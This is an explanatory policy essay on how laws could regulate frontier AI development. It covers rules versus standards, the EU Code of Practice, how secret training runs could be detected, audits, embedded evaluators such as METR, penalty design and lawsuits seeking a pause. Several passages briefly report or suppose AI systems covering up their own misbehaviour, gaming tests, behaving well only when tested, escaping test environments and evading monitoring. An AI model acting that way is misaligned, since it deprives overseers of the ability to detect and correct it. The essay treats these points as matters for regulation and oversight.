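Congress could write a test score or a waiting period into a statute, or it could state an aim and leave the numbers to others. Legal theorists call this a choice between rules and standards. A rule, such as a ban on driving faster than 70 miles per hour, fixes in advance what the law forbids. A standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves a judge or regulator to decide later what the law required in a particular case.

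### What a rule costs and what it saves

In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, Ehrlich and Posner (1974) treated a law's precision as an economic choice. A precise law takes more work to write but makes disputes cheaper to settle. It also prohibits some harmless conduct, allows some harmful conduct and goes out of date.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, put the difference in terms of timing. Officials give a rule its content before people act, while a court gives a standard its content afterward. A rule therefore costs more to write, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. A standard costs more to apply, because people have to pay for advice on what a court might decide, and the court then has to work out the answer itself. The rule is cheaper overall when

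number of applications × saving per application > extra cost of writing the rule.

Suppose officials want to settle how much testing a developer must do before extending a training run. Writing a rule would cost $20 million in studies and hearings, and writing a standard would cost $2 million. Each decision to extend a run would then cost $100,000 in legal and technical advice under the rule and $1.1 million under the standard. The rule costs $18 million more to write but saves $1 million per decision, so it breaks even after 18 decisions. A traffic rule on a busy road would apply to 18 drivers' decisions in about a minute, but ten frontier developers that each made four decisions a year would take a little over five months to reach 18.

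A rule can still make sense when developers are few and disasters are rare, because the law applies every time a developer decides whether to continue. Fast change is a bigger obstacle. If officials had to rewrite the rule every three months at the same cost, each version would cover only ten decisions, and the standard would be cheaper.

Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires. AI companies can afford good lawyers, so this matters less for them than for drivers. But even good lawyers can't predict how a court will apply a standard that no court has applied before, and a small industry produces few cases to learn from. Courts also normally rule after the harm has happened, which is too late if the harm is a model that nobody can shut down.

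Delegation to an agency can reduce both problems. Congress passes a short standard, and the agency works out the right answer and writes it into a rule before any developer has to act on the standard.

Kaplow separated the question of when a law's details are decided from the question of how complex they are, which people often confuse. A single compute threshold misses small, dangerous models because it is simple, not because officials set it in advance. A longer rule that also covered distillation and test results would miss fewer of them, and a judge who applied a standard crudely could miss as many as the threshold does. Kaplow's basic comparison of rules and standards assumes that everyone can see what compliance costs. AI developers know this better than officials do, and under a standard of reasonable care they have a motive to exaggerate the cost of a safeguard.

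### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply these ideas to frontier AI. They use "principle" for roughly what Kaplow calls a standard, and reserve "standard" for voluntary technical specifications. They recommend that legislators begin with broad principles for most duties, and that the law become more specific as knowledge improves.

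Four questions determine how specific a duty should be:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear what conduct would reduce it?
- How much does legal certainty matter?
- Do the companies' interests match the public's?

Another four questions determine who should write the details: who has the expertise and information, how often the details will need updating, whose interests fit the law's aim, and whether the body that delegates can oversee the one that writes. Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine practices that the UK government had listed before its 2023 AI safety summit.

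| Duty | How specific for now | Who should supply the details |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework with capability thresholds | Abstract | The company, under a regulator's oversight |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Abstract | The company |
| Reports to government and others | Quite specific | A regulator |
| Security, including model weights | In between | Regulators and standards bodies, with national security experts |
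| Channels for outsiders to report flaws | Specific for ordinary software, looser for AI models | Regulators for software; standards bodies and companies for models |
| Labels on AI-generated material | Fairly specific | Standards bodies, adapting existing standards |
| Research on AI risks | Abstract | Government institutes for priorities; companies, academics and civil society for methods |
| Preventing misuse | Abstract | Standards bodies for targets; companies for methods |
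| Checks on training data | Abstract | Companies, with advice from standards bodies |

A statute can spell out reporting requirements in detail because governments already know what to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold it. It should set testing requirements in general terms, because drawing out a model's full abilities takes techniques that vary from model to model and that the developer's own staff know best.

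Schuett and colleagues define a safety framework as including a commitment to pause development if the company can't put its promised safeguards in place. Their scheme therefore includes a duty to pause, but each company would write its own trigger, and a regulator would have to object to a weak one.

For this reason they don't recommend principles alone. A legislature might require developers to reduce risks "to an acceptable level", but regulators and independent third parties would closely watch how developers did it. Regulators would need powers to investigate and correct bad practices, and governments would urgently need to hire people able to use them. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices, similar to the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed two years later.

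The law should become more rule-based as good practices emerge and regulators gain expertise. This should happen sooner if adequate safety measures exist and officials can put them into words, if people outside the companies can improve those measures as well as the companies can, or if legal certainty is a main aim. Under a more rule-based approach, officials might list forbidden capabilities or cap training compute. Schuett and colleagues cite the 2023 pause letter when discussing this approach, but they thought the conditions for it had not yet been met.

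They set no date for the change and no test of whether a regulator is ready, so "initially" could last as long as a government underfunds its regulator. A legislator could prevent this by requiring the first binding rules within, say, two years.

Regulation can also start with detailed rules and move toward principles later. US nuclear regulators made this shift from the 1990s because their detailed requirements were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out that the military had developed nuclear technology first, so regulators started with more expertise than the industry. In AI, the companies have more expertise than regulators.

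### Can officials judge what they can't prescribe?

The proposal depends on the claim that assessing a company's safety practices is much easier than specifying them. This is plausible in many fields. A building inspector can spot a bad foundation without being able to design a skyscraper. But Westover and Sheffield's objection to approving models one at a time applies here too. If they are right, an official can't judge a developer's evidence any better than she could write the rule, and the company would be left to judge its own safety practices.

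Events since 2024 support part of the proposal. METR reported three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that testing methods are still unsettled. A legislature that had fixed one method in 2024 would probably have regretted it. The record on access is less encouraging, because Anthropic kept one of its models from the UK's testers before release and redacted much of the evidence METR wanted. Close oversight needs a legal power to demand such access and evidence, and a statute can state that power precisely even if it leaves the safety duties broad.

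The Institute for Security and Technology complained that OpenAI's 2026 proposal was detailed mainly on the preemption of state law. Any statute that begins with principles could create a similar problem, because companies that get preemption first have little reason to hurry the detailed rules. Congress could address this by delaying preemption until the agency's rules take effect.

Schuett and colleagues don't know whether companies' conflicting interests make principles or rules the better approach. A company can interpret a vague principle in its own favor, but it can also game a precise rule, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions tests.

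### One principle drafted three ways

A legislator could turn the principle "do not train a model you cannot control" into a standard, a numerical rule, or a duty to satisfy a regulator, and each version would lead to different mistakes.

| Version | Possible wording | Wrongly permits | Wrongly forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No developer may train a frontier model without reasonable grounds to believe it can keep the model under control. | An uncontrollable model whose developer followed weak but common industry practice | A sound training run that a court condemns in hindsight after a freak accident |
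| Numerical rule | A developer must stop training a model that escapes its test environment in any of 100 trials. | A model that escapes rarely, or only outside tests | A safe model that gets out once through a faulty lock |
| Duty to satisfy a regulator | No developer may start training a frontier model until the agency accepts its evidence that it can keep the model under control. | A model whose developer submits persuasive but mistaken evidence | A safe model whose developer can't supply the proof the agency demands |

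The standard's main weakness is that courts tend to judge what is reasonable by what is customary. If every frontier company tests its models lightly, each can defend its own testing by citing the others'. A court may reject a whole industry's practice as careless, but with so few companies and cases, it may not get the chance before a serious loss of control. The standard's vagueness might also lead a cautious company to cancel a harmless run because its lawyers can't predict how a judge would rule, while a bolder competitor goes ahead.

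The errors of the numerical rule can be calculated. Suppose that legislators would call a model uncontrolled if it escapes in 1 percent of trials, but would tolerate 0.1 percent. The uncontrolled model has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, chance of getting through 100 trials without an escape, which would let its developer continue. The tolerable model has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 10 percent, chance of escaping at least once, which would stop it. More trials reduce the first error but increase the second:

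| Trials, with no escape allowed | Chance that the uncontrolled model passes | Chance that the tolerable model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 10% |
| 300 | 5% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | 63% |

Allowing a few escapes in a longer series of trials would reduce both errors but require more testing. No number of trials would catch a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. The calculation also assumes independent trials, but a model that finds one flaw in the test environment may exploit it every time.

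A regulator could consider more than the number, for example by excusing an escape through a broken lock or rejecting a clean record from an easy test. However, it would have to decide before training starts, when it has the least evidence. Officials also risk more blame for approving a model that causes a disaster than for delaying a useful one, which the public may never hear about. Political pressure can push them toward approval instead. The statute would also need a rule for applications the regulator doesn't answer in time. If an application counts as approved after 60 days without an answer, an understaffed agency will approve models it hasn't studied. If it counts as refused, the same agency will halt the industry.

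A drafter could combine the three versions by stating the standard in the statute, setting the numerical test as a minimum, and letting the agency replace the test or grant a written exception. NIH's 10-liter limit similarly allowed exceptions.

### Who could supply the details

An agency is the most natural choice to set the details if violating them will carry penalties. It can publish a draft, take comments and defend its decision in court, though the Constitution limits how much Congress can delegate to it. Agencies also tend to be slow and to know less than the companies they regulate. Even NIH, which had plenty of scientists, barely changed its recombinant DNA rules for two and a half years.

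Standards organizations bring together specialists from companies, universities and governments. In the EU, a company that follows a standard from an officially appointed body is presumed to have complied with the law. But these organizations often need consensus, which takes time, and industry can dominate their committees. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a regulator keep the power to decide which standards carry this presumption.

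Licensed private verifiers, as in the early version of California's SB 813, could pay experts more than a government can and update their criteria quickly. If developers choose their verifier, though, a strict one will lose clients to a lenient one. The government can revoke a lenient verifier's license, but only if its own staff can tell that the verifier is lenient, so the government still needs its own experts.

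A company that writes its own rules knows the most and can revise them overnight, but it also has the strongest motive to make them easy to meet. State laws that enforce a company's own framework have this weakness.

A negotiated code tries to combine the companies' knowledge with outside pressure. The EU Code of Practice is the fullest example so far.

### How Europe wrote its code

The EU AI Act's duties on systemic risk leave out most of the details. The European Commission's AI Office organized the drafting of a code to supply them. Drafting began on September 30, 2024, with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, and the office planned to finish by May 2025.

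Independent experts drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical risk mitigation. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on companies' internal risk management. Companies, researchers, civil society groups and EU governments took part, and model providers also had separate workshops.

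Before the final text, the experts published three drafts, on November 14 and December 19, 2024, and March 11, 2025, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a page by one of the participants.

- The first draft followed nearly 430 written submissions and set out an outline, without full references to the act.
- The second added details and clarifications, and adjusted the duties to the size of the provider and the risk. According to the European Commission, it drew on meetings in the week of November 18, where participants commented aloud, questioned the chairs and answered polls.
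- The third had a shorter structure. LexisNexis' *Commission experts publish third draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) counts two commitments for all providers, on transparency and copyright, and 16 on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk. The drafters also added a standard documentation form and simplified the copyright measures.

The final safety chapter, published on July 10, 2025, has ten commitments. Fewer commitments don't necessarily mean weaker duties, since drafters can merge two into one.

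The process took a little over nine months, which is fast for a document of this kind, but the code still appeared about two months late and only 23 days before the duties began. The speed also left participants little time to respond. The November meetings began four days after the first draft appeared, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave participants 19 days to send written comments. A deadline like that is harder for a small charity, which may have one person who also does other work, than for a large company that can assign a team of lawyers.

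It is hard to tell how much the companies gained. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament: "Model providers obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code." He also said that legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. His remarks show that providers won some points, but not that they controlled the result.

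More than 1,000 people and organizations helped write the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The chapter covers only five to 15 companies worldwide, according to *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site run by the Future of Life Institute. Those companies had unusual leverage over the drafters because signing is voluntary. The European Commission offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, but drafters who asked for too much risked having nobody sign. Meta refused to sign even the final version. An agency writing binding rules would not need the companies' consent.

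### The case for starting with a principle, and the case against

Legislators can pass a principle now, but would need years to agree on numbers that scientists still dispute. A principle can also cover events that nobody foresaw. The July 2026 break-ins may fall outside the states' detailed definition of a critical safety incident, but if the law simply required companies to keep their agents under control, OpenAI would have trouble arguing that it had complied. Passing the principle also gives a regulator a mandate and grounds to request a budget and question companies. It needs all of these to write good rules later.

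Opponents of delegation can answer that the details determine whether a law meant to stop something actually stops it. A duty to keep models under control could halt every frontier company or none, depending on the test. A legislator who votes for the principle can claim credit for it and leave the unpopular choice to people whom voters can't remove. If the companies' experts dominate the drafting, the industry will decide when it must stop; otherwise, an official may gain the power to shut down a business under a phrase with no clear limits. The Commerce Department's sudden suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 gives that last fear some basis, although the department acted under export controls.

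The objection is stronger for a pause than for the duties Schuett and colleagues mainly had in mind. A company can write a risk assessment under a vague duty and improve it after a regulator complains, but it can't partly stop a training run.

Congress could answer much of the objection by putting a provisional limit in the statute that would take effect on a fixed date unless the agency had issued a better rule. A strict provisional limit would give companies a reason to help the agency finish on time. The EU AI Act has a milder version. If the code of practice had not been ready by August 2, 2025, or if the AI Office had found it inadequate, the Commission could have issued common rules. But the act did not set those rules in advance, so companies could still have hoped to get easier rules by stalling the negotiations.

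## How would a breach be found and punished?

A developer that breaks a pause will probably do it in private. Training takes place in guarded buildings, and a finished model can speed up the company's research without any outsider using it. A regulator therefore needs evidence from the machines or from people inside the company, and a penalty that outweighs what the company gained from the breach.

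### Evidence of a secret training run

Suppose a law forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a company that owns 100,000 chips secretly uses 16,000 of them for such a run, which takes about 181 days.

Investigators would naturally start with the company's own reports, although a company that hides a training run will leave it out of them. Reports still help because a prosecutor can prove that one was false by comparing it with internal records, without having to show that the model was dangerous. However, the state laws don't require companies to list their training runs. Large developers send officials summaries of internal risks, but a secret model that nobody assessed would not appear in them.

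A cloud provider's rental records can point to a large run, but no outside supplier has such records if a developer owns its data centers. The regulator then has to ask for the developer's job logs, which record what each chip was running. The secret run would use about 70 million chip-hours (16,000 chips × 181 days × 24 hours). The company's 100,000 chips supply 876 million chip-hours a year, so the run would use about 8 percent of the annual supply. An inspector who added up the declared uses would find a gap of that size, unless the company had hidden it by overstating how much computing its customers used. If the company owned a million chips, the gap would be less than 1 percent and could be mistaken for a rounding error.

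Electricity use is a weaker clue. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the whole site uses 140 megawatts, of which the secret run uses 22. The total barely changes when the company moves chips from serving customers to training. Training can leave a pattern, because thousands of chips working in step make the load rise and fall. But those swings strain the grid, so operators have a good reason to smooth them out, which also hides the pattern. Power data is more useful for finding a site that the company never declared, since 22 megawatts would be unusual for a warehouse.

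Employees can explain what a run was for and who approved it. If 50 people know about a secret run, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 percent. At half a percent each, it is 22 percent. Colleagues with the same stock options and loyalties don't decide independently, so the real figure could be lower. The engineer who runs the cluster may also fall outside the whistleblower protections in California and Illinois.

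Automation could reduce the number of potential whistleblowers. If AI agents start and supervise most training jobs, perhaps only five people will know about a run. If each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report falls to about 10 percent. The agents may also damage the evidence. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up signs of their own misbehavior, and urged developers to protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. Later that month it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system during three weeks of attacking it.

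### What an audit can establish

An auditor can compare these sources with one another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts verify developers' safety and security claims using deep, secure access to confidential information, including records of how a company divides its computing power, interviews with staff, and the internals of its models. It grades audits by how much confidence their results deserve, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

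| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly assesses a particular system | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
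| AAL-3 | Takes less for granted and examines the full range of systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A company with a secret training run is deceiving its auditor, so only AAL-4 could establish that no such run exists. At AAL-1, an auditor could examine one model thoroughly and never learn that a second exists. An AAL-2 auditor who saw the computing records might notice that 8 percent of the chip-hours were missing, but couldn't be sure that the records were genuine. Congress therefore can't yet rely on an audit to prove that a determined company is obeying a pause. It could still require AAL-2 audits, which would force a cheating company to falsify more records and involve more employees, any of whom might report the violation.

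Timing is another difficulty. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. They recommend periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after major changes or incidents, and automated monitoring in between. Illinois requires only a yearly audit, so a 181-day run could begin and end between two audits, and the auditor would find it only by checking old records.

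Some safety researchers think auditing is premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers don't yet make standardized claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on a benchmark of good behavior may only have learned to game the test. Her objection applies strongly to a law that lets a developer resume work once an auditor accepts its safety case. It applies much less to a limit on training compute, because an auditor can investigate whether a company performed 10²⁶ operations without a theory of what makes a model safe.

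Anthropic called for mandatory outside testing in its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Frontier developers would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of their tests and risk reports. The government could "block or deter" dangerous deployments, and fines would depend on global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Blocking deployment wouldn't stop a company from training a model and using it privately, though Amodei's November outline would cover that too.

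### METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

The fullest test of embedded evaluators is at Anthropic, which announced on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) ("Anthropic grants an NGO employee access") adds that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

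Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture remain off limits. Without the architecture, the team would have to estimate a training run's compute from the number of chips and how long they ran, which may be possible. In a separate review of Anthropic's internal data, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's recent acceleration, so its reviewers had seen a good deal of information about Anthropic's compute use.

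Anthropic can't veto METR's reports on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. A tier between SecureBio's and METR's gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions.

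These terms came out of difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

The separate review, which lasted about 11 weeks, shows how redactions can weaken even a well-informed report. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the version with the company's redactions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said readers had to rely on its judgment more than it considered ideal.

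In a reply published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, since a law meant to slow the industry shouldn't spread the methods that speed it up, but not against showing the evidence to a regulator in confidence.

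METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had reached a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but said the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat, METR also found that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a stronger view from Cotra, who works at METR, that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy.

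The disagreement had no legal consequence, because METR can publish an objection but can't order anyone to stop. A statute could, for example, require a developer to suspend certain work if an evaluator reported that a model had probably crossed a threshold. The suspension would last until the regulator ruled on whether it had.

### Evaluators who depend on consent

According to Infobae, Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners permanently inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose them or send them away. Anthropic chose METR, set the redaction categories and entered the arrangement voluntarily.

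METR doesn't depend on developers for money. It accepts no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Developers do provide it with model access and tokens (computing credits). More importantly, it can't assess unreleased models if a company denies it access, and an evaluator that fears losing access may soften its criticism.

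The published record gives some support to both sides. In May 2026 METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and criticized its use of a staff survey with a small sample. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR more access later that year. But in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot review of internal models at four companies, the evaluators said they had tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that a company could leave the process silently at any time and that METR had set a high bar for challenging redactions. If companies can leave silently, the public can't infer anything from a company's absence from a report.

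Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, which would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. They would also impose a waiting period on people moving between auditors and developers. An independent body would accredit auditors and remove bad ones, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the firms that audit listed companies.

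A legislature could go further by letting the regulator assign the evaluator and funding the evaluations through a levy on all covered developers. The evaluator would send its full findings to the regulator, and the developer could ask for redactions only in the public version. A developer that ended the evaluator's access would have to stop the covered work.

Developers would reasonably worry about security under such a law. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with access to several leading developers would be a valuable target for spies, so the law would also need to set security requirements for evaluators.

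### Penalties in the enacted laws

The maximum fines differ widely, so it helps to compare them for one example company with $40 billion in annual turnover.

| Law | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Share of $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 0.0025 percent |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.0025 percent, then 0.0075 percent |
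| EU AI Act, Article 101 | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3 percent, or $1.2 billion |

The company takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 set maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, and even the larger would have been less than a tenth of 1 percent of the company's annual revenue.

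SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. The act also leaves open how to count violations. If a developer skips the same promised test on ten models, the attorney general could claim ten violations and seek $10 million, while the developer could argue that its single decision was one violation.

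The European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties. It can also fine one that ignores a request for documents, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. Enforcement tends to begin with information requests, because a company can be fined for hiding evidence before anyone has proved that it breached its safety duties. The Commission can then evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

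As well as punishing a provider, the Commission can use Article 93 to order it to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has uncovered, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can first open talks with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. Restriction, withdrawal and recall concern a model's availability on the market, so to stop a company from training or privately using a model, the Commission would have to rely on its power to demand risk reduction. The company could dispute whether that power extends that far.

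### How the sanctions compare

| Sanction | Effect on the forbidden work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | None directly | A rich company can treat it as a cost |
| Order to withdraw a model | Ends sales | The company may keep using the model internally, and nobody can recall downloaded copies |
| Loss of a license | Makes all further covered work illegal | The law must first require a license |
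| Injunction | Stops the work that a court names | The order must be precise, and someone with a right to sue must ask for it |
| Criminal liability for individuals | None directly, but managers may refuse to approve the work | Prosecutors need proof beyond reasonable doubt |
| Civil suit for damages | None directly | Victims must usually wait for harm and prove its cause |

S. 5493 includes prison terms of up to 20 years because managers would have to serve them personally, even if their company paid their legal bills. But prosecutors and officials may hesitate to jail a well-known executive or close a company with thousands of customers, and a company that expects them to hesitate has less to fear. A regulator with only extreme penalties might also leave small breaches unpunished.

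Civil suits have no fixed maximum, unlike a $1 million fine, but a company can't pay out more than it owns. Once the possible damage exceeds the company's value, a worse disaster costs its owners nothing more, so the threat of a suit no longer deters them from risking one. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in a securities filing on November 10 that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

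An order to delete the model would be better suited to a pause. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used this remedy on a small scale. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models built with pictures from users it had misled. A company that had to delete a model it trained during a pause would lose the time it had gained and the money it had spent. The order would have to cover every copy and any smaller model distilled from the original, and an inspector would have trouble proving that no employee had kept the weights.

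### When does breaking the law pay?

A breach is profitable, on average, when

gain from avoiding the delay > chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose the company would lose $500 million in profit by obeying a 90-day pause. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. Hawley's proposed minimum of $1 million a day would bring the penalty to $90 million, which is still too low. A $1.2 billion fine would deter the company if it thought the chance of detection was above 42 percent (500 ÷ 1,200).

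Suppose the forbidden training run cost $1 billion. If the regulator also ordered the model deleted, a company that got caught would lose that money, the $500 million gain and the fine.

| Fine | Chance of detection needed if the company keeps the model | If it must delete the model |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | No chance is high enough | 33 percent |
| $1.2 billion | 42 percent | 19 percent |

Deletion thus allows even California's small fine to deter breaches, as long as inspectors catch about one in three, and allows the larger fine to deter them with fewer inspectors. Better detection would achieve little in California without deletion or a much higher fine, because a company that expected to get caught would still profit from the breach.

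The $500 million figure may be far too low. The leading US companies are only a few months apart, so a 90-day advantage could decide who leads the market. If the company valued that lead at $5 billion, a 3 percent fine would not deter it even if every breach were detected, and the fine would have to exceed 12.5 percent of turnover. A company that expected to become dominant before any court ruled might ignore even a fine that large. In that case, a regulator would need the power to stop the run while it was under way.

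These sums treat the company as a single calculating person, which exaggerates how readily it would cheat. Executives care about their reputations, employees might resign, and large customers might cancel contracts after a public finding of a breach. But these pressures work only if someone discovers the breach and announces it.

### Enforcement so far

The FTC has opened an inquiry into leading AI companies. It can demand documents and testimony, but opening an inquiry doesn't mean it has found a violation.

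The most ambitious attempt to enforce a pause came from private groups. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI (Elon Musk's AI company) in San Francisco Superior Court. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The Alliance had declined to endorse the Sanders and Casar bill, but the suit it joined would have a similar immediate effect.

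According to Athrappully, the plaintiffs want an immediate injunction to stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* reports that they also want the court to ban work on AI that continuously improves without human oversight.

Since no statute requires a pause, the suit relies on California's law against unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code. Athrappully reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of violating state policies on developing frontier AI safely, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorized access. They cite the July attack on Hugging Face, and a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm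 autonomously.

The plaintiffs first have to show that they may sue. Section 17200 requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers. A 2023 California Supreme Court decision supports their argument. The court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to the company's policy, provided that the time was not merely preparation for the lawsuit.

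Winning the injunction would be harder. "More capable than their most capable current model" is hard to apply, as "more powerful than GPT-4" was in the 2023 letter, because a model can improve at coding while getting worse at something else. A judge needs a clearer standard to punish disobedience as contempt. California courts also normally require plaintiffs who win an injunction before trial to post a bond to cover the defendants' losses if the order later proves wrong, and halting five of the largest AI developers could cost billions. The judge might also decide that the legislature should settle a question this large.

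Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence that AI systems have got around safety controls credible but calls the claims about human extinction speculative. A judge persuaded only by the evidence about safety controls could therefore order stronger containment of AI agents during tests without restricting training. A suit that doesn't win a freeze could still help detect breaches, because plaintiffs whose case survives the early motions can demand internal documents and question executives under oath.

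### Can anyone enforce the White House Accord?

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Amodei likens this to his own proposal for embedded evaluators, but a company could probably keep the pledge by hiring an ordinary outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, and no agency can fine a company just for breaking it.

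The FTC could punish some breaches indirectly through consumer protection law, which lets it act against statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. If a company advertised that independent experts had examined its newest model when none had, the FTC would have a plausible case. It generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order on privacy.

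Securities law protects investors in a similar way. It has become more relevant to Anthropic, which was preparing in November 2026 to sell shares to the public. If the documents for a share offering misstate an important fact, buyers who lose money can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. A company that falsely told investors it had an outside auditor would be taking a serious risk.

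Neither route helps much with a vague promise, because courts often treat phrases such as "committed to safety" as too general for anyone to rely on. A broken promise is also not necessarily a lie, since the company may have meant it at the time. A plaintiff would have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise or later made false statements about what it was doing. Securities claims also depend on investors losing money. A company that secretly broke a safety pledge might get ahead of its competitors and see its share price rise, leaving investors with no loss to sue over until someone exposed the breach.

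Frank warnings help a company defend itself against claims by investors, but other plaintiffs can use them against it. Anthropic told investors in a filing that a catastrophe might be uninsurable, which made it harder for them to claim later that it had hidden the danger. The nonprofits in San Francisco cite the same filing as evidence that the company knows its work is dangerous.

The government could give the accord more legal force by writing its pledges into purchasing contracts. Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring audits in public procurement, especially for systems used in health and defense. A supplier that knowingly made a false claim of compliance to get paid could owe the government three times its losses under the False Claims Act. A company could avoid this liability by giving up federal contracts. It could also escape most consumer and securities claims by truthfully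 announcing, before it acts, that it no longer intends to keep the promise.

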